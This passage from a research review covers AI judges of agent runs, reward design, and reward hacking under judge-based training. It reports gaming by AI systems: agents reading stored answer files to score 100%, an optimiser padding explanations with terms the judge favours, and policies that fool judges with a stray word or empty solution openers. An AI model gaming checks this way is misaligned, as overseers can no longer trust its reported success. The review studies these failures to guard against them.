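| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 148 (60%) | 68 (27%) | 32 (13%) |
| All | 1,131 | 555 (49%) | 289 (26%) | 287 (25%) |

People accepted 75% of the flags but only 49% of the critiques, so about a third of the flags on real errors came with a poor explanation. Pisupati and colleagues report figures of about 88% and 65% for the strongest judge, but no judge reaches either figure across all its flags.

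People accepted a slightly larger share of the flags from Qwen3-235B than of those from GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. But Qwen3-235B flagged fewer real errors on the same runs, 216 against 362. Nobody searched the unflagged steps, so Counsel doesn't measure how many errors every judge missed.

The labels don't quite match the four failures either. "Poor reasoning" covers both wrong and inadequate explanations, and the label for flags that should not exist covers both invented faults and real faults placed at the wrong step. The prompt also told judges to report any inefficient or unnecessary step, which may have encouraged doubtful flags.

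### Agent GPA: 267 of 281 errors

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (short for Goal-Plan-Action), measured how many known errors judges find. They used 59 runs of a web-research agent in which experts had labelled 281 errors. Six judges, all based on Claude Sonnet 4, each looked for one kind of problem, such as a badly chosen tool or a departure from the plan. The baseline was a single judge with a general prompt. People then checked whether the judges' written reasons identified each labelled error and cited the right step.

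| | Six GPA judges | Baseline judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 267 (95%) | 154 (55%) |
| Found and placed at the right step | 241 (86%) | 138 (49%) |
| High-impact errors found, of 129 | 129 | 102 |

The judges varied widely in how well they identified the step where an error occurred. The judge for tool calls found 124 of 128 errors but placed only 52 at the right step. An agent that used its critiques to revise particular steps would often change the wrong one.

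Recall does not measure how often a judge reports faults that don't exist. Jia and colleagues also report precision for each judge, but they calculate it only over the 281 labelled errors. The tool-call judge's precision therefore falls when it reports an error that belongs to another judge's category, but not when it reports a fault in a sound step.

There is some evidence that the judges reported too much. The efficiency judge found 93% of the efficiency errors, but its scores on a three-level scale matched a person's on only 36% of the runs. Jia and colleagues suspect that it marked runs down for problems unrelated to efficiency.

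The six judges also differ from the single-judge baseline in several ways. They produce more text, and their prompts included examples from similar runs. The combined setup finds many more known errors, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dividing the work.

### A judge inside a self-improving agent

A judge's mistakes can do more harm when a program keeps changing an agent to get better verdicts from the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops for contract review, legal compliance and code quality. One model diagnoses the agent's failures, a second proposes changes to the agent's prompt, and a third reviews the proposal. Software then reruns the tests and keeps the change only if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

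In one case, a judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human contract reviewers. The optimiser found that the judge favoured certain terms, and instructed the agent to open every explanation with a set text full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

Some of those new passes may have been deserved. Wahi also describes an agent that correctly objected to a revenue target in a services contract but failed because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. A judge this rigid rejects sound reasons along with bad ones, and adding the phrase would get either kind passed. In another contract, an agent flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, and the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon instead.

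The optimiser also tuned a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The judge exactly matched the reference scores on 80% of 15 directories, but with the same prompt it matched only 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories. If its scores for those 15 were the same both times, it matched 12 of them and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting is a plausible cause, but the reference scores could also explain the gap, because people scored the 15 and a model tuned to imitate those people scored the other 39.

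Errors outside the judge had similar effects. A software bug reversed some human labels, so an agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses appeared to be wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Other agents found old result files that contained the answers and scored 100% on 47 cases, compared with 68.1% without file access. One of the cases had a fault that made it impossible to pass honestly, which exposed the cheating. Wahi now plants such cases.

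Wahi's main remedy is to let fixed rules and test results override the models. In about 50 rounds, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of those had the reviewing model's approval but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The evidence comes from single runs with one family of models, and most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases.

### Do a judge's reasons drive its verdict?

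The most effective change to Wahi's code judge was having it write its reasons before its score. With the same rubric, agreement rose from 23 to 28 of the 54 repositories. The gain is small, and the version that matched 23 was the worst of five earlier versions. The original prompt had matched 25.

A reason written after the verdict can leave out what decided it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two answers and then give a reason. They attached invented labels to the answers, such as "old (1950)" and "new (2025)". Swapping these labels changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions, and how often Claude 3 Haiku did by 71 points on creative writing. Neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its reasons on factual questions, but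 its choices still shifted by 32 points.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a stricter procedure for judging summaries. The judge first writes notes quoting the source, can't edit them, and must base its scores on them alone. With this procedure, misleading labels influenced the judge much less.

Reasons can matter even if the verdict forms early. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studied fact checking by a diffusion model, which can fill in words in any order. The model settled on a verdict within the first few passes, but the verdict still depended strongly on the quality of the justification. When the experimenters forced the model to keep a wrong verdict, it wrote a justification for the right one in 44% of cases.

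Training a judge only on its verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues did this, the match between the judge's reasons and people's fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding good reasons along with correct verdicts raised the match to 0.37. It also improved the verdicts. The larger of two models reached 82.0% accuracy on the benchmark JudgeBench instead of 75.7%.

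Comparing B with both A and C, as in the planted-fault test, also checks the reason a tactic judge gives for its verdict. If the judge cites C's missing loop as the reason B and C differ, but also calls A and B different though both have the loop, something else was influencing it.

### Do critiques help agents more than verdicts?

They do when the critic knows something that the agent doesn't. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, gave models up to five attempts at tasks that required specialised knowledge, and counted how many of the requirements that the first attempt failed were met in the best later one:

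| What the model received before trying again | Requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier attempts | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and the fact that they failed | 34.4% |
| Earlier answers and a critique by a model without the grading rubric | 36.8% |
| Earlier answers and a critique by a model with the rubric | 73.8% |

An uninformed critique helped no more than a fresh attempt. Some of the informed critique's advantage came from revealing part of what the test would check. On programming tasks, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that it had "failed" raised its success rate 17 to 26 points above that of independent attempts. Yen and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to work out for itself why its code had failed.

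Agents don't always act on a critique. Claude Opus 5.5 classified 842 revised answers as addressing none of the feedback (22%), some of it (34%) or all of it (44%). In one task, GPT-5.2 was supposed to decline an off-topic question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant, but it answered. After receiving feedback on this mistake, it still answered the question and changed only the side job it recommended.

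A written summary can make results worse. In *MoMHa* (2026), a model that revised a text-classification system reached 41.0% accuracy when it saw only scores, 34.9% when it also saw a summary, and 57.0% with the full records. The summaries probably hurt because they hid which call had failed. "C's total is too low" would hide the missing loop in the same way.

Pisupati and colleagues tested critiques during τ-bench runs. A judge checked each of GPT-5-mini's outputs and could request one retry, with its critique attached. Adding twenty critiques that people had labelled "spot on" to the judge's prompt improved the agent's results slightly. Adding rejected critiques, or a mixture of the two kinds, made no significant difference.

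Critiques also seem useful as training text. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) found that replacing critiques with "correct" or "incorrect" generally gave worse results. Zeng and colleagues compared training on critiques with training on corrected actions, using four models on customer-service and shopping tasks, but didn't test verdicts alone. Critiques alone beat corrections alone in all eight combinations of model and task, by an average of 5.0 percentage points, or 3.1 without the one combination where the difference was 17.7.

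Their expert could see the reference solution and the grading criteria. When it could not, success fell by an average of 7.5 points across three models, and two of the three did worse than models trained only on the informed expert's corrected actions. A trusted run like A might give a critic of run C some of the missing knowledge, because A contains the loop that C lacks.

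## Grouping runs by tactic and rewarding them

Reinforcement learning produces a batch of runs for each task, often eight or sixteen. A developer who wants to reward runs for the tactic they use has to sort the whole batch by tactic, and any sorting errors make the rewards wrong.

### From pairs to groups

The obvious method is to ask the judge about every pair and group the runs that match. Eight runs make 28 pairs, and the 28 verdicts may conflict. Suppose run D reads received payments, as B does, but stops at the first page with fewer than five. The judge matches A with B and B with D, but not A with D. If "same tactic" has one fixed meaning, two runs that both match B must also match each other, so at least one of the three verdicts is wrong.

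These conflicts arise because the judge decides each pair separately. It may overlook a difference in one pair and notice it in the next, or compare the two pairs at different levels of detail. It may also accept a small difference in each pair, as in the chain of page limits from A to C.

A program can turn conflicting verdicts into groups in several ways. If it joins any two runs that the judge matched, a single false match can merge two tactics. Two tactics with four runs each have 16 cross-tactic pairs, so a 5% false-match rate gives a 56% chance of a merge if errors are independent. If the program instead requires every pair in a group to match, a single false split breaks up the group. Six runs of one tactic form 15 pairs, so a 5% false-split rate would break up the group 54% of the time, again assuming independent errors.

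A compromise is to choose the grouping that contradicts the fewest verdicts. For A, B and D, three groupings tie, each contradicting one verdict. But if a fourth run, E, matches all three, grouping all four together contradicts one verdict, and every other grouping contradicts at least two. There are only 4,140 ways to group eight runs, so a program can try them all.

The developer can also put all the runs into one prompt and ask the judge to assign each to a group. This takes one call, and the groups can't conflict. But the developer no longer sees the conflicts that would have exposed errors, and the grouping may depend on which other runs are in the prompt. Eight long runs can also easily exceed 32,000 tokens, the length above which judges did much worse in Plan-RewardBench.

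### Clustering solutions to maths problems

Two studies tested how well language models group solutions, but both used mathematics rather than agent runs. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to sort correct solutions by "approach". Two approaches differ if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently, or view it differently, for example through coordinates instead of pure geometry.

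The judge works in two rounds. It first groups the solutions within chunks of up to eight. A program then picks one representative from each group, and the judge groups the representatives. Every other solution joins its representative's final group. For 64 solutions, this takes nine calls, while comparing every pair would take 2,016. Grouping up to 64 solutions for each of 150 problems cost about $7. The second round can merge groups but never split them, so if the judge wrongly puts a rare approach into a common group in the first round, that approach is lost unless its solution is picked as the representative.

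Lee and colleagues compared the judge with people on 80 pairs of solutions, chosen so that about half shared an approach. Two annotators labelled each pair and agreed on 80% of them. They agreed on 91% of the algebra pairs but only 67% of those in geometry or in counting and probability. The researchers settled the disagreements. The judge matched the final labels on 85% of the pairs, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.7.

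A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also scored 85%, but the two judges made different errors. The reported figures imply these counts:

| | GPT-5.2 correct | Claude Sonnet 5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed (64 pairs) | 62 | 57 |
| Annotators disagreed (16 pairs) | 6 | 11 |

Both judges then counted approaches in solutions by five versions of a small model, one from before reinforcement learning and four trained in different ways. The measure was coverage, the number of different approaches to expect in a random sample of $N$ correct solutions. If there are $M$ solutions in groups of sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots$, it is:

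$$\text{coverage} = \sum_i \left(1 - \frac{\binom{M - n_i}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that the sample misses group $i$ entirely. A sample of four from eight solutions in groups of six, one and one has a coverage of 2.0. If the judge wrongly splits the group of six into two groups of three, coverage rises to 2.86, although the solutions haven't changed.

Every kind of training reduced coverage under both judges, but the ranking of the trained versions differed between them. The version rewarded for varying its equations ranked first of the four trained versions under GPT-5.2, with coverage of 1.88, and last under Claude, with 1.71. Repeating the training with other random seeds changed coverage by about 0.1, so the ranking may be mostly noise.

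Lee and colleagues also report a precision of 0.87 to 0.98 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 on a different task, picking out distinct plans for solving a problem. The plans are short outlines written to be different, so they are probably easier to compare than full solutions.

The clustering prompt would need changes before it could sort agent runs. With early versions, the judge split solutions too readily, so the final one includes an instruction to merge them when in doubt and a list of differences, such as verification steps, that never justify a new group. A judge that followed this rule might well put A and C together, because the difference is that C doesn't check for further pages.

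### Stable groups can still be wrong

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, tested whether a judge's groups depend on which other solutions it sees. They measured this with the Rand index, the share of pairs that two groupings treat in the same way. Among $n$ items, let $a$ be the number of pairs that both groupings put together and $b$ the number that both keep apart:

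$$\text{Rand index} = \frac{a + b}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If one grouping of eight runs has groups of six, one and one, and another splits the six into two groups of three, they disagree on the 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of runs that the split separates. They agree on the other 19 of the 28 pairs, so the index is 19/28, or 0.68.

Like raw agreement, the Rand index can be high by chance. Suppose one grouping pairs up eight runs as 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, and another as 1–3, 2–4, 5–7 and 6–8. They have no group in common, but their index is 0.71 because both put most pairs of runs in different groups.

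The judge first grouped all the solutions to a problem, then grouped random subsets from scratch. Petrov and colleagues compared each new grouping with the original one, restricted to the same solutions. They gave the judge three versions of the solutions:

| What the judge read | Solutions by people | Solutions by people and models |
|---|---|---|
| Short summaries | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| Full solutions | 82.3% | 79.4% |
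| Keywords for the main techniques | 79.1% | 80.0% |

Summaries gave the most stable groups. Petrov and colleagues suggest that full solutions distract the judge with detail, while keywords leave out too much. Even with summaries, the judge changed its decision on whether to group two items together for about one pair in eight when it saw a different selection. In training, a run could likewise gain or lose reward because of the other runs in its batch.

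A judge can get a perfect stability score without grouping runs accurately. It would score 100% if it put every solution in one group, or if it consistently sorted runs by the endpoint they call. Petrov and colleagues ruled out the single-group case by inspecting the groups. They didn't measure accuracy, because they think a problem can have several valid groupings, depending on the level of detail. A developer who fixes the level of detail for tactics could measure accuracy against human labels.

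### Paying for a match

Once the judge has compared or grouped the runs, a developer can reward opposite behaviours. A match reward gives a bonus to runs that use the same tactic as a trusted run such as A. A rarity reward favours successful runs whose tactic is unusual in the batch.

There seems to be no published study that trains an agent on a judge's verdict that its run matches a reference run's tactic. The effect of the judge's errors on such a reward is easy to work out, though. Let $t$ be the true-match rate, the share of runs with the reference's tactic that the judge accepts, and $f$ the false-match rate, the share of other runs that it accepts. With a bonus of one point, a run with the right tactic earns $t$ points on average and any other run earns $f$:

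$$\mathbb{E}[\text{bonus} \mid \text{same tactic}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{bonus} \mid \text{different tactic}] = t - f$$

Since $t$ is 1 minus the false-split rate, this gap equals the paired score from the planted-fault test. Ugare and Chandra's better prompt accepted 93.0% of equivalent patches and 17.1% of non-equivalent ones, so a judge with the same accuracy would create a gap of 0.76 points.

A positive gap means the bonus favours the right tactic on average, but many bonuses may still go to the wrong runs. If only 10% of runs use the trusted tactic, 62% of the same judge's bonuses would go to runs that don't use it. Random errors of this kind mostly add noise, which more runs can average out.

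Systematic errors are worse. Suppose a judge always overlooks missing paging loops but judges every other difference well. Its overall gap might be 0.7, but the gap would be zero for runs like C, so no amount of training would teach the agent to read the other pages. The developer should therefore measure the gap separately for each kind of difference.

False splits cause a different problem, because they train the agent on details that aren't part of the tactic. On the four-transaction account, A, B, C and the run that didn't filter by month can each get one point for a correct answer and one for matching A. If the judge rejects B because of its endpoint, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the group-relative advantages are +1.41 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1.41 for the fourth run. B gets the same advantage as C, and the agent learns A's endpoint along with its tactic.

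ProofRank, a benchmark by Petrov and colleagues, is the closest test of such a verdict. It asks models to solve maths problems with a named technique, and a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, decides whether each solution really uses it. The judge agreed with GPT-5.4 on 86 of 100 correct solutions. Petrov and colleagues examined the other 14 and sided with GPT-OSS-120B on five, so its accuracy is about 91% if both models were right whenever they agreed. Its nine errors were on solutions where the solver tried the technique and abandoned it, or used it only for a minor step. A tactic judge could make the same mistake with a run in which the agent starts a paging loop, gets an error, and adds up whatever results it has.

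ProofRank also shows that models can't always follow a tactic on request. GPT-5.6 Sol did so correctly in 90.8% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 52.1%. A match bonus can't help if no run in the batch uses the trusted tactic, because then no run should earn it.

### Credit for steps and for skills

Other methods reward parts of a run without checking whether its whole tactic matches a reference. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from one such method, GiGPO, which gives credit to single steps. GiGPO finds states that several runs of a task reached, compares what each run did next, and adds the resulting step-level advantage to the advantage of the whole run.

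If every request is a separate step, A and C are in the same state after reading the first page. A then requests the second page, while C adds up the payments. On the twelve-transaction account, A's choice leads to the right answer and C's doesn't, so GiGPO can assign credit at the step where they diverge. On the four-transaction account, both choices lead to the right answer, so step-level credit can locate the difference between A and C but can't show which choice is better.

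*SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) rewards skills, which are larger than a single step but smaller than the whole plan. A model breaks earlier solutions into subgoals, and a program clusters similar subgoals into a library that grew to 424 skills for maths and 503 for tool use. Each skill has its own scoring rubric and list of common mistakes. During training, a small model matches each subgoal in a run to a skill, and GPT-5-mini scores it from 0 to 3 under that skill's rubric. For example, one skill is drawing a conclusion from bounds. If a whole number $c$ must be below 44.75, a solution that doesn't go on to state $c \le 44$ loses a point.

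The table compares this with a baseline in which the same judge scored individual steps without the library. BFCL is a benchmark for calling tools, and AIME25 a maths competition. The model is Qwen3-4B and the scores are percentages:

| | Before training | Step scores | Skill scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 43.3 | 51.7 | 63.3 |
| BFCL, overall | 33.0 | 44.6 | 51.3 |
| BFCL, several turns | 19.4 | 28.6 | 33.3 |

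The skill rubrics did better, but the result depends heavily on the judge's share of the reward. The judge's scores made up 30% of the reward and the final answer 70%. When Jiang and Ferraro changed the judge's share to 10%, 50% or 70%, the overall BFCL score fell to 33.3, 36.1 and 29.9 respectively. All three scores are well below the step-level baseline, so some of the rubrics' advantage at 30% may be due to luck or tuning.

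A rubric for reading paginated lists could include "stops after the first page" as a common mistake. C would then score lower than A and B even on the small account, and the difference in endpoint wouldn't affect the scores. Unlike a match reward, skill scores don't favour one tactic over another if an agent carries out both well.

### Paying for rarity

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat whatever already works, which can hurt when a user can try several answers. Lee and colleagues took problems that allow several approaches, had GPT-5.2 supply the approaches, and compared sets of 16 solutions by Llama-3.2-3B. A majority vote was right 45.0% of the time when all 16 solutions followed one approach and 57.4% when they covered four. The gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 69.8%, when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own approaches.

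Rewarding solutions for looking different doesn't achieve this variety. Lee and colleagues trained a model with a bonus for correct solutions whose wording differed from the others. Between training steps 25 and 100, the wording became more varied, but 80.6% of the increase came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, therefore group solutions by approach before rewarding rarity. The model under training writes eight solutions to each problem, and the judging takes three stages:

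1. A larger model from the same family reads all eight, states its criteria, and explains which solutions belong together. For maths, the prompt tells it to separate only "completely distinct" strategies and to ignore differences in sub-steps or implementation details.
2. A second model extracts the groups from this explanation.
3. Another call turns them into a list of eight numbers, one per solution, such as 1, 3, 2, 2, 1 and so on.

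Splitting the work lets the first model explain its reasoning freely while the training software still gets a list that it can read.

Each solution's advantage is then multiplied by a weight that depends on the size of its group:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{f_i^{\alpha}}, \qquad A_i' = w_i A_i, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Here $A_i$ is the usual group-relative advantage, $f_i$ is the number of solutions that use the same approach as solution $i$, including $i$ itself, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\alpha = 0$, all weights are 1 and the advantages are unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$, a solution that is one of four with the same approach keeps a quarter of its advantage, while a solution with a unique approach keeps all of it.

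Because the weights multiply the advantages, they have no effect when all eight solutions are correct: every advantage is then zero, however varied the solutions are. The count $f_i$ also includes failed solutions, so a correct solution loses weight when others try the same approach and fail. The weights shrink penalties too, so a failed attempt at an unusual approach is penalised more than a failed attempt at a common one, which works against exploration.

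Hu and colleagues measured the results by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. They averaged it over all values of $k$ from 1 to $K$ to get a score called AUC@K. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were:

| Test | $K$ | Before training | Ordinary training | Rarity weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (maths) | 64 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (maths) | 64 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
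| OlympiadBench (physics) | 64 | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| MedCaseReasoning (medicine) | 64 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |
| AIME (maths) | 256 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (maths) | 256 | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |

Training with rarity weights scored higher than ordinary training in every row of the table. The gains are clearest on AIME, where ordinary training left the model worse than before. The gains in medicine are tiny, and on Humanity's Last Exam with the larger budget, training with rarity weights only matched the original model's score.

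These scores measure success, which can rise without any new approaches. Hu and colleagues also collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems and checked how many of the human methods appeared among a model's correct answers in 32 attempts. The trained model found more methods than before training on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five methods, up from two. But they compared it with the untrained model, so we can't tell whether the rarity weights did better here than ordinary training would have.

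Lee and colleagues had less success with similar rewards, and an independent judge found fewer approaches afterwards than it found after ordinary training.

### When the judge groups the runs wrongly

Suppose an agent makes sixteen runs of a task and eight succeed. Each success then has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Six of the successes share one tactic, P, and the other two use tactics Q and S. To keep the example simple, none of the failed runs uses these tactics, and $\alpha$ is 1. The advantages of the successful runs after weighting depend on how the judge groups them:

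| Judge's groups | Each P run | Q run | S run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: six, one, one | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| P split by endpoint into three and three | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| P split by endpoint into five and one | 0.20 for five, 1 for the other | 1 | 1 |
| Q merged with P | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 |

With correct groups, every tactic gets a total weight of 1, however many runs use it. Splitting P's six runs into two groups of three doubles each run's weight and raises P's total to 2, even though the runs still use the same tactic. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each run's weight would rise by 41% instead.

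The uneven split is worse. Five runs call the usual endpoint and one calls another, and that one gets five times as much credit as each of the others. Training would push the agent towards the unusual endpoint even though both do the same job. The advantage would disappear once the agent used both equally often, but by then it would have learned only to vary the endpoint name.

False splits reward cosmetic variety, but a false match suppresses the real variety that the reward is meant to encourage. When the judge groups Q with P, the Q run loses 86% of its credit, so training does little to reinforce the only run that did something different.

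Even correct verdicts can do harm. Suppose that on the four-transaction account, seven of the eight successful runs read every page and one, C, reads only the first. If runs share a tactic only when they behave the same way, C's tactic is rare, so C gets seven times as much credit as each of the others. A judge that overlooked C's missing loop would do less harm here, because it would give all eight runs equal credit.

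The same verdict is therefore useful for a match reward but dangerous for a rarity reward. A developer who rewards rarity should first test the runs on larger accounts, so that C fails, or compare runs by intent, so that a forgotten loop doesn't count as a new idea. A judge following Hu and colleagues' instruction to ignore implementation details would probably group C with the other runs.

### Encouraging variety without a judge

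Developers can avoid the judge's errors by defining in advance what should vary. In Fu and colleagues' method, TJPO, a program describes each run by a list of numbers, such as how often the agent visited each location in ALFWorld. A run's diversity credit is its average distance from the other runs in a batch of $G$:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} d(v_i, v_j), \qquad A_i' = A_i + \lambda\,\frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{\sigma_c}$$

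Here $v_i$ is the description of run $i$, $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the credits, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to variety. Each run needs its own credit, since a bonus shared by the whole batch would cancel out.

TJPO adds its diversity credit, so it can encourage variety even when every run succeeds. Suppose eight runs succeed, seven by the same route and one by another. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the unusual run gets +0.79 and the others get −0.11 each, leaving aside GiGPO's step-level credit. A barely different route would get as much credit as a long detour, for the same reason that tiny rating differences can become large advantages. Failed runs can get diversity credit too, though it usually won't outweigh their penalty for failing.

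In ALFWorld, credits for varied locations raised the measured variety among successful runs from 0.086 to 0.132, while the success rate fell slightly, from 91.6% to 90.5%. Credits for varied types of action lowered the success rate more, to 86.8%. Fu and colleagues also used a second formula, which rewards a run for widening the batch's overall range. With that formula, action credits left the success rate at 91.6%, but location credits lowered it to 87.8%.

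They then tested whether the variety was useful, on tasks that have more than one solution:

| | GiGPO alone | With location credits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| User forbids some locations | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Some needed locations are unavailable | 77.9% | 85.4% |

The agent did slightly worse under normal conditions and clearly better when something blocked its usual route. This is good evidence that varied behaviour can help an agent cope with change, at least when the change affects what the developer chose to vary.

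The developer's description, rather than the judge, now determines what counts as different. If it lists endpoints, B earns credit for its endpoint. If it lists only the records that a run read, A and B look alike, and C looks different whenever there is a second page. TJPO would then reward C for being unusual, just as a rarity reward would.

In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) reward the agent only for success on the task, not for variety. Before each action, the agent writes a short strategy in plain language. To vary the strategies, the software samples them at a higher temperature than the rest of the output, which makes less likely words more common. Some attempts also start from an earlier strategy for the same task. The agent must criticise that strategy and propose one that avoids its flaws if it failed, or write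 a new one inspired by it if it succeeded.

Earlier work rewarded variety with a trained classifier, but they decided against this because a classifier is hard to apply to sequences of strategies and actions. Raising the sampling temperature for everything doesn't work well either. An agent that operates a phone, for example, may then tap slightly different points on the same button, whereas a different strategy can lead it to try another button.

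On AppWorld, Szot and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 36 easy tasks and tested it on 57 new ones. The model solved 47.8% of the new tasks before training, 49.3% after ordinary training and 66.6% after training with the new method, averaged over three training runs. The agent given ordinary training also wrote a strategy before each action, so the gain of about 17 points, or ten tasks, came from the new method's sampling and its use of earlier strategies. The method also beat ordinary training by 7 to 15 points on new tasks in coding, phone control and a simulated household.

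In coding, the agent learned to solve problems that the original model seemed unable to solve. The original model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. With ordinary training, the agent solved 64% on a single attempt, and with the new method it solved 73%. But the method depends on the model's ability to generate alternatives, and it hardly helped a model with 600 million parameters.

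These results show that the agent found more solutions, but not that it knows more tactics for each task. Szot and colleagues didn't group the successful runs by tactic, and two different strategies can lead to the same actions. For example, an agent might announce "check the transaction history" in one run and "look up received payments" in another, but read every page in both.

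## What happens when an agent is trained against a judge

A judge can be accurate enough to measure an agent but not accurate enough to train one. Suppose a judge wrongly passes any failed run whose closing message assures the user that the agent checked everything, and 1% of an agent's failed runs end that way. A developer who only measures the agent with this judge will overestimate its success rate by less than one percentage point. But if the developer trains the agent on the judge's verdicts, failed runs with the message get a higher reward than failed runs without it, so the agent learns to write the message more often and the judge's error rate rises.

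Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts. For a response $y$ to a task $x$:

$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the score the response deserves, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The bias, $B$, is the amount a judge adds or subtracts for features such as length or a confident tone, regardless of the quality of the work. In these terms, reward hacking is training that raises the average $B$ while the average $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls.

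### Why noise slows learning and bias steers it

Suppose the noise in a judge's scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the judge adds 0.1 to the score of any run with a reassuring closing message. If two runs are equally good, the one with the message wins only about 59% of comparisons. But across 5,000 runs with the message and 5,000 without, the noise in the difference between the two average scores shrinks to about 0.006, while the bonus is still 0.1. Training has a similar averaging effect, because each step moves the policy slightly towards responses that scored above the rest of their group, and a training run scores tens of thousands of responses.

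For yes-or-no verdicts, let $t$ be the share of correct responses that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong ones. If the errors are random, a response's expected reward is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = f + (t - f)\,r^*$$

Here $r^*$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group's mean removes $f$ and leaves the true signal multiplied by $t - f$, the same gap that determines the value of a match bonus. A gap between 0 and 1 slows learning but doesn't change its direction. The policy learns nothing useful if the gap is zero, and learns to give wrong responses if the gap is negative.

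*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that this account mostly holds for random errors. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Slower learning can also produce a worse agent if the training budget is fixed.

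The formula treats $f$ as a constant, but the policy can raise $f$ if the judge's mistakes depend on something the policy can put into its responses.

### Why the error rate at the start is a poor guide

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer. They trained two small models and, in some runs, deliberately corrupted the program that gave the rewards. When the program was accurate, the models improved from about 20% correct to 90%.

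Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Even a program that rejected every answer written in English did no lasting harm to one model, which learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Wrongly accepting answers was more dangerous. In two experiments, the program accepted any response that contained a certain word. In the first, the word was a polite opener, and the model learned to put it in front of mostly correct working. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy stopped rising at 64%. In the second, the word was the name of a programming language, and the model learned to write code for the sum and make up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

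To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a feature $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

$S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the feature, and $A^*$ is the advantage each would get from an accurate program. $C(t)$ is positive if responses with the feature tend to be better than the others in their group. When the program wrongly rewarded a common feature whose $C(t)$ was negative, training collapsed. When $C(t)$ was positive, accuracy levelled off too early, because the policy already earned full reward and had little left to learn from. Rare features with a negative $C(t)$ usually disappeared before they could do harm.

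The number of errors a program made at the start didn't predict how much it harmed training. One program accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy levelled off. Another accepted wrong answers only on one side of the right one. It made fewer mistakes at first but did more harm, probably because it taught the models to aim too high or too low.

### The policy that stopped answering

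*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case with a real judge, which came about by accident. Zhao, Liu and colleagues were training a policy on reasoning problems with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's response matched it. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Most were phrases that normally introduce a solution, with no solution after them, and the judge kept accepting them. Gupta and Joshi report that one such phrase eventually made up 94% of the outputs.

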